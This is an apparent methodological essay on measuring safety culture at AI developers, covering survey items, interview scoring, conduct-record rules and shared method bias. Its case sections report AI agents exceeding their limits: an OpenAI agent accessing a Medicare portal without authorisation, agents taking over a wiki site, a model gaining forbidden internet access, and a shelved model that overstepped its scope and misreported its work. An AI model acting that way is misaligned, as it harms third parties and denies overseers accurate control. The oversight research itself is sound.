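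| Raising concerns | "People here who raise safety concerns are treated as well afterwards as they were before." | "Think of the last person you know of who objected to a decision on safety grounds. Without naming them, how did others treat them over the next few months?" |
| Learning from incidents | "After a safety incident here, we change how we work so that it is less likely to happen again." | "Describe the most recent safety incident or near miss you know about. What changed afterwards, and how do you know whether it worked?" |

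Raters then score each interview answer against the descriptions below. They use 2 and 4 for answers that fall between two descriptions.

| Facet | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety before schedule | Leaders launched with the check unfinished, or overruled its result without giving a safety reason. | Leaders shortened the check, or launched with a known problem and a promise to fix it later. | Leaders postponed or restricted the launch until the check was complete and serious problems were resolved. |
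| Raising concerns | The person lost pay, responsibilities or their job, and the interviewee connects this with the objection. | The person suffered no formal penalty, but colleagues or managers treated them as a nuisance or left them out. | The person kept their role and standing, and managers continued to ask for their views. |
| Learning from incidents | The company made only an immediate repair, or a similar incident happened again for the same reason. | The company investigated and announced changes, but the interviewee cannot say whether anyone follows them. | The company made a change that the interviewee can describe, and later checked that it worked. |

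The middle description for raising concerns is based on the subtle blame at the German plant. Staff there had formal guarantees of anonymity and protection from punishment, so a scale that covered only dismissals and demotions would have missed the problem. If an interviewee knows of no relevant case, the raters should record a missing score rather than a 3, because not knowing of a case isn't evidence of a middling culture.

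The questions are about past events because employees can report what they saw more reliably than they can predict what leaders would do. They are about the company rather than the person answering because people tend to describe their own conduct favourably. In the British survey, challenging unsafe practices had the highest average of any dimension, at 4.40, and workers rated it with statements such as "I challenge procedures if they do not seem safe". Accountability, which was largely about how the organisation treated other people, had the lowest, at 3.44. British nuclear workers may be excellent at challenging one another, as Siegl and colleagues believe, but they may also have rated themselves generously. If nearly everyone at every developer gives themselves a 4 or 5, the answers will not distinguish the companies.

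Ratings by the British regulator's inspectors give some support for this choice of facets. Sixty-seven inspectors rated the safety performance of the 15 organisations, and the researchers used the ratings to sort the organisations into low, medium and high performers. Survey scores for senior leadership, accountability and reporting were higher among high performers than medium ones, but scores for challenge were similar. Because the inspectors rated overall performance and not each survey dimension, their ratings show that the survey is related to an outside judgement of safety, but they don't show that its dimensions measure different things (discriminant validity).

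Before using the items, researchers should ask a few employees to think aloud as they answer. Siegl and colleagues did this with 14 people and found that answers about "leaders" depended on which leaders the person had in mind, so they asked about senior leaders and line managers separately. In the later survey, line managers averaged 4.12 and senior leaders 3.77. An AI researcher may trust her own manager but doubt the executives who approve launches, so the item on safety before schedule specifies senior leaders. To apply Marsh and colleagues' correction for measurement error, a full survey would need at least three items per facet.

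The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) advises against reducing interview findings to numbers, because this loses what makes them valuable, and favors interviews with few fixed questions. That advice suits a plant assessing its own culture, but the matrix needs interview scores. A reasonable compromise is to ask the three scored questions first, in the same words and order each time, and then hold an open conversation that nobody scores. That conversation could reveal differences in causes like those Schöbel and colleagues found, without affecting the correlations.

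### Sampling and anonymity

Researchers have to decide who counts as staff and apply the same rule to every developer. Badia and colleagues found that contractors and employees saw their plants differently, and 57% of the Spanish workers who stated their employment status were contractors. If a study included contract staff at one AI developer but not at another, researchers could mistake the effect of employment status for a difference in culture.

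The mix of jobs among respondents also affects the average score. Suppose safety teams make up 10% of a developer's staff and give an average score of 2.5, while everyone else gives 4.0. The average for the whole company is 3.85, but if safety staff are keener to take part and supply half the answers, the raw average falls to 3.25. Researchers can correct this by weighting each group by its true share of the workforce, but only if they know those shares. This weighting does not correct for differences within a group, such as unhappy engineers being more likely to reply than contented ones.

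A random sample from a complete staff list avoids much of the problem. Haber and Shurberg used surveys of all staff at some organisations and of a random 20% at those with more than 3,000 people. Many people may still not answer. The IAEA warns that response rates below 70% weaken a survey's validity, and the rates at the two German plants were only 38% and 44%. A low response rate harms a matrix most when the reasons for not answering differ between companies, because this changes the companies' relative positions.

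Getting a staff list requires the developer's help, which may make employees suspicious. EFCOG recommends that senior leaders publicly support an evaluation but limit their involvement, and suggests using an independent third party where bias is hard to control. For AI developers, an outside organisation could receive the list, send each person their own link and keep the answers from the employer.

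Anonymity is harder to promise in a small team. At the German plants, members of the works council, which represents employees, objected to collecting details such as age, position and department because these could reveal who had answered. Schöbel and colleagues left these details out, so they could not compare subgroups statistically. In the Spanish survey, workers could leave such questions blank, and 324 of the 4,326 did not state whether they were employees or contractors.

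A matrix of companies needs less detail than the researchers in either study wanted, because its survey scores are company averages. The researchers building it need to know each respondent's employer and broad type of job, but they have no reason to publish results by team. They should also avoid publishing averages for groups with nearly the same members. Anyone who knows the average for 40 people and the average for 37 of them can calculate the average for the other three.

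Interviews cannot offer the same protection, because the interviewer knows who is speaking. The IAEA notes that interviewees may therefore hold back, especially if they think the interviewer represents management. An account of a particular launch may also identify the speaker even without a name. Interviewers can reduce the risk by working for an outside organisation and keeping the recordings from the developer, since only the scores need to enter the matrix.

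The survey and interview should include different employees, so that one person's mood or grievance cannot affect both scores. Researchers can divide the staff list at random before contacting anyone. This leaves fewer people for each method, and the interview will have the smaller sample because it takes longer.

How many interviews are enough depends on how much employees at the same company agree. Let *k* be the number of people who answer and *p* the proportion of the variation in individual answers that lies between companies. The reliability of a company average is then

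*kp* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*)

Suppose *p* is 0.10, again an invented figure. Fifty survey answers per company give a reliability of 0.85, but 12 interviews give only 0.57. These reliabilities limit the correlation between the two averages to √(0.85 × 0.57), or about 0.70. Thirty interviews would raise the interview's reliability to 0.77 and the limit to about 0.81. With only a dozen interviews per company, researchers could easily mistake the effect of too few interviews for a disagreement between methods.

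### Interviewers and raters

Interviewers should not see the survey results until they have finished their interviews. An interviewer who knows that employees gave their leaders poor marks may press harder for examples of rushed launches, and raters who know this may interpret an ambiguous answer more negatively. The IAEA makes the leader of an assessment team responsible for preventing the results of one method from biasing another. It also asks the team to analyse the results of each method separately before combining them. At AI developers, the safest arrangement is to have different people run the survey and the interviews.

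Two raters should independently score every answer from a transcript. Removing the names of the company and its products will help hide which company is being scored, although a well-informed rater may still recognise a famous incident. The study should keep both scores to calculate how well the raters agree, and use the average in the matrix. If the raters discuss their scores first and record only the agreed figure, nobody can tell how reliable the scoring was.

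High correlations within the interview, like those in Burwen and Campbell's study, can come partly from how the answers are scored. A rater who has just heard a vivid account of reprisals may mark the same person's answers about launches and incidents more harshly. To prevent this, raters can score every interviewee's answer about launches, then every answer about raising concerns, and then every answer about incidents, with the transcripts in a new random order each time. Interviewees may still let a general opinion of their employer influence everything they describe.

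## Turning company conduct into scores

Press reports alone are a poor basis for a record of company conduct, because journalists cover pauses, breaches and dismissals but seldom cover launches that go ahead as planned.

Suppose developer A planned two launches last year with a serious risk unresolved and postponed both, while developer B planned 12 such launches and postponed three. A postponed 100% of these launches and B 25%, but a simple count would make B look more careful because it had three postponements to A's two. B missed nine opportunities to put safety first, and a record built from headlines would leave them out.

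### Listing the decisions

Researchers should therefore begin by listing the occasions on which each facet could have shown itself. These occasions are the denominator.

| Facet | Occasions to list (denominator) | What counts in the company's favour (numerator) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety before schedule | Planned launches of frontier models with a serious risk that someone had identified and nobody had resolved | Launches that the company postponed, restricted or cancelled because of the risk |
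| Raising concerns | Employees who raised a safety concern, inside the company or in public | Those who still had their pay, role and responsibilities a year later, or lost them for a documented and unrelated reason |
| Learning from incidents | Incidents that the company has known about for at least six months | Incidents after which the company changed how it works and documented a later check of the change |

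Another useful indicator is the share of incidents that a company reported to affected parties within 14 days of finding out about them. Coders need only two dates per incident to score it. It doesn't measure learning, because a developer could warn everyone promptly and then let the same thing happen again. Researchers who want it in the matrix should treat it as a fourth facet and add a matching interview question and survey item, such as "When our systems affect another organisation, we tell it promptly".

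The indicator for raising concerns is the hardest to score from outside. Its denominator is the number of people who raised concerns. Staff reports made under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which covers AI safety concerns and retaliation, could supply that number, but OpenAI holds them. Outsiders mostly hear about disputes that reached the press or a court. If coders can't establish the number, they should record a missing score rather than a zero, because a zero would mean that everyone who raised concerns had suffered for it.

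### Writing the rules first

Each rule should state which events count, when timing starts and stops, what evidence coders may use, and what they do when evidence is missing. Researchers can test the rules on events from an earlier year, revise them, and publish a dated final version before collecting the study's data.

One person should gather the documents and remove the names of companies, models and executives. Two other people should then score the documents separately, without having seen the survey or interview results. Giving these coders only the information the scoring rule requires also leaves less room for bias. For example, they might see only the date a company learned of an incident and the date it told the affected party. The documents should not include staff testimony or published ratings, because these can carry the same information into more than one method.

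Each event should also count toward only one facet. If a single pause raised a company's scores for both safety before schedule and learning from incidents, the coding itself would create part of the correlation between those facets.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

In August 2026, OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold, according to the newsletter thezvi. On 20 September, one of its research models gained internet access it was not supposed to have. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most powerful models. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Meanwhile, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model it had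 planned to release in October.

These decisions look like evidence that leaders put safety before schedule. OpenAI gave up training time, and news of the shelved release came a day before its annual developer conference. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved the model because it had fallen short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done.

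A sceptic could answer that both pauses followed security incidents, starting with the July breach of the software platform Hugging Face, so OpenAI was repairing failures rather than preventing them. OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart. It might have shelved the model for commercial reasons alone, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product.

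Outsiders cannot observe motives, so the rule should ignore them. For each planned launch with an unresolved serious risk, coders could give:

- 1 if the company postponed, restricted or cancelled the launch and stated what would have to change before it went ahead
- 0.5 if it did so without stating a condition that outsiders could check
- 0 if it launched as planned.

The score for this facet is the average across launches. GPT-6.1 Astra would earn 0.5 because it had a planned date and a safety reason, but Jain's comment that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" gives no threshold. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not name them. Coders would also have to score the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, by checking whether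 the restrictions on its release addressed that risk.

The two pauses belong under learning from incidents if the rules assign any stop within 60 days of a major incident to that facet. The rules need a tie-break like this because Altman also gave misalignment in unreleased models as a reason for the August pause. In September, OpenAI barred internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI therefore made a change and then checked it, though the evidence is its own account. The rules should state whether such accounts are enough and apply the same standard to every developer.

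### The Medicare notification

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian portal for Medicare statistics, run by the government agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government released in November to show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, at least 29 days later.

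ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers weaknesses the company finds in other people's software, also includes a checking step, in which a security engineer reviews each report before it goes out. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

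The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI took "way too long" and objected to its use of a public inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, he also said Altman had admitted the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

The government was also slow. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. An earlier audit, covered in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, found that the agency had reported 117 of 165 data breaches (71%) to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them. This does not excuse OpenAI, but the audit figure is an example of a proper indicator because it has a numerator, a denominator and a fixed number of days.

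A workable rule is to start the clock on the earliest date when a company document identifies both the incident and the affected organisation, and to stop it when the company sends a specific warning to an address that the organisation provides for such warnings. The 36 hours before anyone read the email would therefore not count against OpenAI. The severity of the breach and the reason for the delay would not affect the score.

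OpenAI fails under a 14-day limit. Under a 30-day limit, the result is uncertain because the company may have recorded the incident before 12 August. Anyone who picks the limit after reading this timeline is in effect picking the score. OpenAI's own disclosure framework doesn't supply a limit. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports targets of six and 12 business days for publishing simpler cases, but no fixed timetable for larger investigations, which may involve notifying third parties.

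Counting from the breach would give 83 days. (The figure of 84 combines the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.) But most of that time passed before OpenAI knew what had happened, so the count mainly measures how long the company took to detect the problem.

This indicator should not count whether a company publicizes an incident, because the affected organization may want a say in what is published. OpenAI's reports of 16 September covered six other incidents without mentioning Medicare, which looks evasive, but two days later the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

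The Medicare case is also only one of many. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and a fair score would need the dates for all of them.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks, included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

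One can defend the change on safety grounds. If a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and a modest promise is worth more than an ambitious one if the company will keep only the modest one. But competition is also the most likely reason for a developer to rush, so the new policy withdraws the promise where it would matter most. The policy also leaves Anthropic to judge what counts as a significant lead.

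Coders do not have to decide who is right. In Schein's terms, a pledge is an espoused value, so withdrawing it changes what the company says it will do. If coders deducted a point for this, Anthropic would score worse than a rival that had never promised anything, which would reward companies for making no commitments.

The rule could instead depend on whether the conditions for a pause already existed when Anthropic removed the pledge. If internal assessments from before the change show that safeguards were inadequate and development continued, the company broke its promise. This would earn a 0 under safety before schedule, provided the list of occasions includes decisions to continue development as well as launches. If the conditions did not exist, coders note the change without scoring it, then score what Anthropic does the next time it faces a serious risk without a clear lead. The assessments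 may well be confidential, in which case the score is missing.

### Disclosure, law and size

Even careful rules can favour the wrong company, most seriously because companies differ in how much they disclose. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. It also knew that its agents had taken over a German wiki site but did not disclose this, and later said the episode was not a security incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened.

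Incidents that outsiders discover independently can help separate a company's openness from its safety. Suppose, again with invented figures, that developer A has disclosed 16 incidents and developer B only four. Outsiders then find ten incidents at each company, of which A had already disclosed eight and B two. This suggests that A discloses about 80% of its incidents and B about 20%, so the estimated totals are 16 / 0.8 and 4 / 0.2, or 20 each. If so, A looked four times worse only because it was more open. The estimate assumes that outsiders are as likely to find an undisclosed incident as a disclosed one. If companies hide the incidents that are hardest to find, the true totals are higher.

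Using shares instead of counts does not remove this problem, because a company that publishes only the incidents it handled well will get an excellent score.

Legal requirements can also make an indicator useless. If the law obliges every developer to publish a safety framework and all of them comply, they all earn the same score, and no correlation can be calculated from scores that don't vary. Documents like OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company describes as "focused on specific regulatory obligations", may soon stop distinguishing developers. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code of practice also sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. Once every company meets those deadlines, researchers will need an indicator that goes beyond the legal minimum, such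 as whether a company warns affected parties whom the law does not mention.

Larger developers have more opportunities to fail. If every launch carries a 5% chance of a serious lapse, a developer with four launches a year has a 19% chance of at least one lapse, and a developer with 20 launches has a 64% chance. Scoring companies only on whether they had any lapse would therefore penalise the second developer for its size. Using the share of launches with a lapse corrects for this on average, but that share is unstable when there are few launches. One lapse in four launches gives 25%, and the same developer may well have 0% the next year. Combining two or three years of data makes the scores steadier, provided the culture has not changed over that period.

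### Survey scores and performance at US nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have decades of such records. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared records of this kind with a staff survey from the summer of 2010, which had 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, or 97% of the operating nuclear plants in the United States. It correlated each plant's average survey score with 11 performance indicators for 2010 and again for 2011. Negative correlations mean that plants with better survey scores had fewer problems. The results for six of the indicators follow.

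| Indicator | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety allegations made to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings attributed to wider weaknesses | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Staff accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Six of the 11 correlations were statistically significant in 2010 and seven in 2011, so survey answers and recorded performance were related, but only moderately. A correlation of −0.37 means that the two measures share about 14% of their variation, and even with 63 plants, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to −0.57.

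The 2011 results are more persuasive. The 2010 indicators cover the whole calendar year, so some employees answered the survey after a shutdown or a critical inspection and may have rated their plant lower because of it. That can't explain a correlation with events in 2011. Morrow and colleagues describe the same-year relationships as generally stronger, but for the overall survey score the 11 correlations average −0.26 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011.

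The evidence for separate facets is much weaker. The survey's measure of willingness to raise concerns should be the best predictor of allegations to the regulator, but it correlated with them less strongly (−0.16 in 2010 and −0.38 in 2011) than "questioning attitude" did (−0.41 and −0.48). This fails Campbell and Fiske's second rule. The survey's facets were also hard to tell apart, with willingness to raise concerns and prioritising safety correlating at 0.79. The significance levels show that this figure is based on plant averages, so even averaging over many employees did not separate the facets.

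The number of allegations is an ambiguous indicator. Morrow and colleagues suggest that staff go to the regulator when they lose confidence in the plant's own procedures, but a high number could also mean that people feel safe to speak. Researchers have to decide in advance whether a high number counts as good or bad. The allegation figures are also raw counts, not adjusted for workforce size, whereas the shutdown figures are rates per 7,000 hours of reactor operation. One plant had 66 allegations in 2010, compared with an average of six, and a single extreme value like that can strongly influence a correlation.

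Morrow and colleagues warn that one survey cannot show that culture caused the differences in performance, and that the results may not apply to other industries. AI developers have nothing like the nuclear industry's standardised records, so weaker correlations among them could reflect poorer indicators rather than a weaker link between culture and conduct.

### What auditors could add

Much of what the rules above require is inside the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent auditors receive secure access to non-public material, including governance records, information about training and computing resources, and interviews with staff. For a conduct record, this would mainly supply the missing denominators and dates:

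- Minutes of launch decisions would show which risks were unresolved, what date had been planned and who decided to go ahead. They would include the launches that never made the news.
- Records of how a company used its computers would show whether a paused training run really stopped.
- An internal incident log would give the day on which OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach, where the public documents give only a latest possible date.
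- Reports of concerns, matched with personnel records, would show what happened to the people who spoke up, including those who never complained.

The proposal describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more internal access and relies less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible, according to the proposal. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of today's assessments. An audited conduct score would therefore be better than a public one, but the company could still have influenced it.

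For example, in a pilot review of OpenAI earlier in 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several non-public weaknesses in the company's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Coders who accept only independent evidence would therefore give no credit yet under the rule for learning from incidents.

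If only some developers admit auditors, researchers should keep the public and audited scores separate. Auditors will find failures that outsiders would have missed, so a combined score would penalise the companies that let them in. Researchers can calculate a public score for every developer from the same kinds of sources. For developers that also have an audited score, the gap between the two gives an idea of how much is missing from the public record. Auditors' interviews with staff should not count towards the conduct score, because the conduct record and the interviews could then agree because both rely on the same employees.

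## How shared method variance inflates agreement

Researchers can survey half of a developer's staff and interview the other half, but everyone who answers still works for the same company and may own shares in it. If employees at one developer describe its safety culture too favorably and employees at another do not, the first developer will score too high in both the survey and the interviews. The two methods will then agree partly because their results share this bias.

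### Errors that a survey and an interview can share

An error of this kind changes the correlation between company scores only if it is larger at some companies than at others. The last column of this table therefore gives an invented reason why each error might vary between companies.

| Error | Effect on an employee's answers | Why it might differ between developers |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Employees who like their company rate it more favourably than it deserves. | One developer's staff joined for its mission, another's mainly for the pay. |
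| Fear of identification | Employees leave out criticism in case it reaches their managers. | One developer recently dismissed someone for talking to outsiders. |
| Wish to look responsible | Employees give the answer that a careful person would be expected to give. | One developer's public image depends on being the cautious one. |
| Mood | Recent events make all of an employee's answers more or less favourable. | One developer has just raised money, and another has just cut jobs. |
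| General impression | An overall opinion of the company influences the answers about every facet. | One developer has a product that its staff are proud of. |

*Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on such errors in studies of organisations. It includes another source of error, which is people's own theories about which qualities go together. People who find a leader charismatic tend to rate that leader as effective too, even when this is inaccurate. Similarly, an employee might assume that a company with brilliant researchers is also careful.

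Putting different employees in the survey and the interview doesn't help when job cuts have lowered the mood of the whole workforce.

### What shared error does to the correlations

A simple model treats each company's score as the sum of three parts:

score = *t* × facet + *m* × method + error

Here "facet" is the company's true position on the facet, "method" is the systematic effect of how it is measured, and "error" is random. If all the scores have a variance of 1, *t*² is the share of variation from the facet and *m*² the share from the method. With *t* = 0.7 and *m* = 0.5, the facet accounts for 49% of the variation, the method for 25% and random error for 26%.

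The model assumes that facet and method effects are independent, so that companies with a better safety culture have neither more nor less flattering employees. It also assumes that random errors are unrelated to each other and to everything else. The validity coefficient for a survey (1) and an interview (2) is then

*t*₁*t*₂ + *m*₁*m*₂φ

where φ is the correlation between the two method effects. If the methods share no error, φ is 0 and only the first term remains. For two different facets with a true correlation of ρ, the first term becomes ρ*t*₁*t*₂ and the second stays the same. The table gives the results when ρ is 0.5.

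| Correlation | φ = 0 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same facet, survey with interview | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Different facets, survey with interview | 0.245 | 0.445 |
| Gap between the two rows above | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Different facets, both from the survey | 0.495 | 0.495 |

The shared error raises the correlation between methods for the same facet from 0.49 to 0.69, although neither method measures the facet any better than before. It also adds 0.20 to the correlation between different facets across methods, so the gap between the two correlations does not change. Campbell and Fiske's comparison of these correlations therefore still works when an error affects all facets equally.

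Another test requires the validity coefficient, which is the correlation between two methods' scores for the same facet, to exceed the correlation between different facets measured by the same method. Without shared error, the validity coefficient is 0.49, just below the correlation of 0.495 between different facets in the survey. With shared error, it rises to 0.69 and easily passes. The correlation within the survey can't rise in the same way because both scores already contain the method's full effect. A survey and an interview of the same workforce could therefore pass this test because of their common bias.

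A high validity coefficient may also mean that both methods are accurate. If the survey and interview shared no error and *t* were 0.83 for each, the coefficient would again be 0.69, but the correlation between different facets would be about 0.34 instead of 0.445. Better measurement widens the gap between these two correlations and shared error does not, so a researcher should compare them before concluding that the interview is accurate.

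### When the assumptions fail

Fear probably affects answers about reprisals more than answers about launch dates. Suppose that, in both methods, *m* is 0.7 for raising concerns but only 0.2 for safety before schedule, while *t* stays at 0.7, φ at 0.8 and ρ at 0.5. The validity coefficients become 0.88 for raising concerns and 0.52 for safety before schedule, and the correlation between the two facets across methods is 0.36. The gap is about 0.52 for raising concerns and about 0.16 for safety before schedule, but would be 0.245 for both without shared error. Raising concerns therefore appears to be the better measured facet, even though its answers are more biased.

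Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, note that early critics had found that the 1959 rules tacitly assume equal method effects. Spector, Rosen and colleagues (2019), in *A New Perspective on Method Variance*, argue that method variance has several sources, which can affect each measure differently. Researchers therefore need more than an average gap across all facets, and should ask whether employees have a particular reason to distort their answers about each one.

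Facet and method effects are probably not independent either. Where managers punish critics, employees have the most reason to flatter the company, so the method effect is highest where the facet is lowest. If facet and method effects correlate at −0.3 in both methods, the coefficient of 0.69 falls to about 0.61. The companies' scores also move closer together, so the worst developer looks closer to average than it is.

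### How large method variance is

The 25% in the example is close to published estimates. Podsakoff and colleagues bring together seven analyses that used statistical models to divide the variation in published data into the same three parts. The estimates of method variance ranged from 18%, in analyses including Lance and colleagues' *Method Effects, Measurement Error, and Substantive Conclusions* (2010), to 32%, in Doty and Glick's *Common Methods Bias* (1998). The table includes five of the seven analyses and the average of all seven.

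| Analysis | Data | Trait | Method | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cote and Buckley, 1987 | 70 matrices from several fields | 42% | 26% | 32% |
| Williams and colleagues, 1989 | 11 matrices on jobs and work environments | 48% | 25% | 21% |
| Doty and Glick | 28 matrices from the social sciences | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| Ketokivi and Schroeder, 2004 | 164 manufacturing plants | 36% | 18% | 46% |
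| Lance and colleagues | 18 matrices | 40% | 18% | 42% |
| Average of all seven | | 41% | 24% | 33% |

(The 1989 figures are medians, so they do not add up to 100%, and neither does the average.)

The study of manufacturing plants is the closest to a comparison of AI developers because its cases were organisations. Three people at each plant, including the plant manager, rated its market performance. Method variance averaged 4% for ratings of price but 25% for ratings of quality. One explanation is that a price is a definite number, whereas pride can influence how people rate quality. Questions about AI developers should likewise produce less bias when they concern a definite event.

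None of these percentages is precise. Marsh and colleagues report that the standard model for separating traits from methods often fails to reach a solution or gives impossible results such as negative variances. This happens even with data simulated to fit the model, and experts disagree about which alternative to use.

Podsakoff and colleagues compared correlations from one source with correlations from two, using 233 relationships from 59 meta-analyses. For pairs of favourable qualities, such as job satisfaction and commitment, the correlation was on average 1.65 times as high when the same people rated both. They call this an inflation rate of 165%, although the increase is 65%. The middle 60% of the ratios ran from 1.09 to 2.18. In the worked example, the ratio of 0.495 to 0.245 is about 2, which is above average but within that range.

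Some of that difference may not be bias, because a colleague often has to guess how satisfied someone is, and poor guesses lower the correlation between sources. The ratios also concern different qualities, so they show how much a single source can blur the distinction between facets, not how much it inflates agreement on one facet.

### Whether random error cancels the inflation

Some researchers think the danger is exaggerated. Paul Spector argued in 2006, in *Method Variance in Organizational Research*, that the belief that a shared method automatically inflates correlations had become an urban legend. Doty and Glick found a 26% bias in observed relationships and called it a cause for concern, but did not think it invalidated many findings.

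Lance and colleagues made the most specific reply. They accepted that shared methods raise correlations, but concluded that random error lowers them by almost the same amount. The example closely matches their conclusion. Two facets with a true correlation of 0.5 have an observed correlation of 0.495 within the survey, because imperfect measurement of the facets lowers the correlation by 0.255 and the shared method raises it by 0.25.

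But the effects cancel almost perfectly only when the true correlation is about 0.5. If the facets were unrelated, the survey would still give a correlation of 0.25, and if the true correlation were 0.8, it would give only 0.64. The effects cancel at a true correlation of 0.3 with Lance and colleagues' own average shares, and at about 0.59 with Doty and Glick's. The correlations between safety facets in the nuclear surveys were often above both figures, so a single survey might understate how closely the facets are related.

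The reply also concerns relationships between different qualities, and it is less reassuring about validity coefficients. We can compare two hypothetical pairs of methods, each with 26% random error.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| *t* for both methods | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| *m* for both methods | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| φ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Same facet across methods | 0.49 | 0.495 |
| Different facets across methods (ρ = 0.5) | 0.245 | 0.37 |

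The validity coefficients are nearly equal, but half of the agreement in pair B is shared bias. Random error keeps pair B's coefficient at a believable size but does not make it more informative. The shared bias shows up in the correlation between different facets.

### When biases hide agreement

Method effects can also push survey and interview scores in opposite directions. If frightened employees complain in an anonymous survey but praise the company in interviews, fear lowers the developer's survey score and raises its interview score. If fear varies between developers, φ is negative.

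With φ at −0.8, the validity coefficient in the original example falls from 0.49 to 0.29. Weaker measures can show no agreement at all. If *t* = 0.5, *m* = 0.6 and φ = −0.7, the coefficient is 0.25 − 0.252, which is almost zero, even though a quarter of the variation in each score comes from the facet. A researcher who saw only that coefficient would conclude that at least one method had failed.

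In the rest of the matrix, these weaker measures would correlate at about −0.13 across methods for facets with a true correlation of 0.5. A set of negative correlations like this is a reason to suspect opposing biases, because it would be odd if developers that delay risky launches were worse at learning from incidents.

Biases can also distort the correlations between different facets. Campbell and Fiske point out that such a correlation can be zero because a negative relation between traits cancels a positive relation between methods. In the original example with φ at 0.8, two facets with a true correlation of −0.4 would correlate at about zero across methods. With that baseline, all of the 0.69 would look like agreement, although 0.20 of it would still be shared error.

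Method variance lowers the observed correlation between two qualities whenever the method effects are less closely related than the qualities themselves, even if the method effects are positively correlated, according to a 1988 analysis by Cote and Buckley cited by Podsakoff and colleagues. Without random error, the facet would account for 66% of the variation in the example and the method for 34%. Two facets with a true correlation of 0.5 would then correlate across methods at 0.60 if φ, the correlation between the method effects, were 0.8, but at only 0.40 if φ were 0.2.

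### Preventing shared error

Podsakoff and colleagues recommend designing studies to prevent method bias, and using statistical corrections only for a specific bias that researchers can measure. The most effective step is to collect the measures from different sources. Besides putting different employees in the survey and the interview, researchers can divide the survey itself. In 2009, Schulte and colleagues split each work unit into seven groups and had each group rate a different aspect of the unit's climate. An employee's general impression of the unit could then affect the ratings of only one aspect.

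Dividing respondents among facets reduces precision. If a tenth of the variation in individual answers lies between companies, as assumed earlier, 50 survey answers per company give a reliability of 0.85. Dividing those 50 people among three facets leaves about 17 for each and lowers the reliability to 0.65. A developer with thousands of employees can make up the loss by surveying more of them, but a small developer doesn't have enough employees to do so.

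Neither kind of split removes a bias that the whole workforce shares. To address that bias, the study needs scores that do not come from employees, which is the main reason to include a conduct record. The record's method effect should be nearly unrelated to those of the surveys and interviews, unless the same news story has influenced all three.

Leaving time between two measurements reduces the effect of mood on the correlation between them. For pairs of favourable qualities, correlations were on average 1.21 times as high when researchers measured both at the same time rather than at different times. This difference was smaller than the one for source, where correlations were 1.65 times as high when both measures came from the same source rather than different ones. In the studies that Podsakoff and colleagues cite, delays of three weeks to a month noticeably reduced correlations, but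 a delay of one hour did not. Podsakoff and colleagues doubt that waiting affects the habit of giving generous or socially acceptable answers. An employee who hopes to sell shares in the company will probably still have that reason to answer favourably a month later.

A long gap between the survey and the interview is also risky, because a major incident or a change of leadership in between could change the AI developer and make the two scores differ. A gap of about a month, with the same dates for every developer, is a reasonable compromise.

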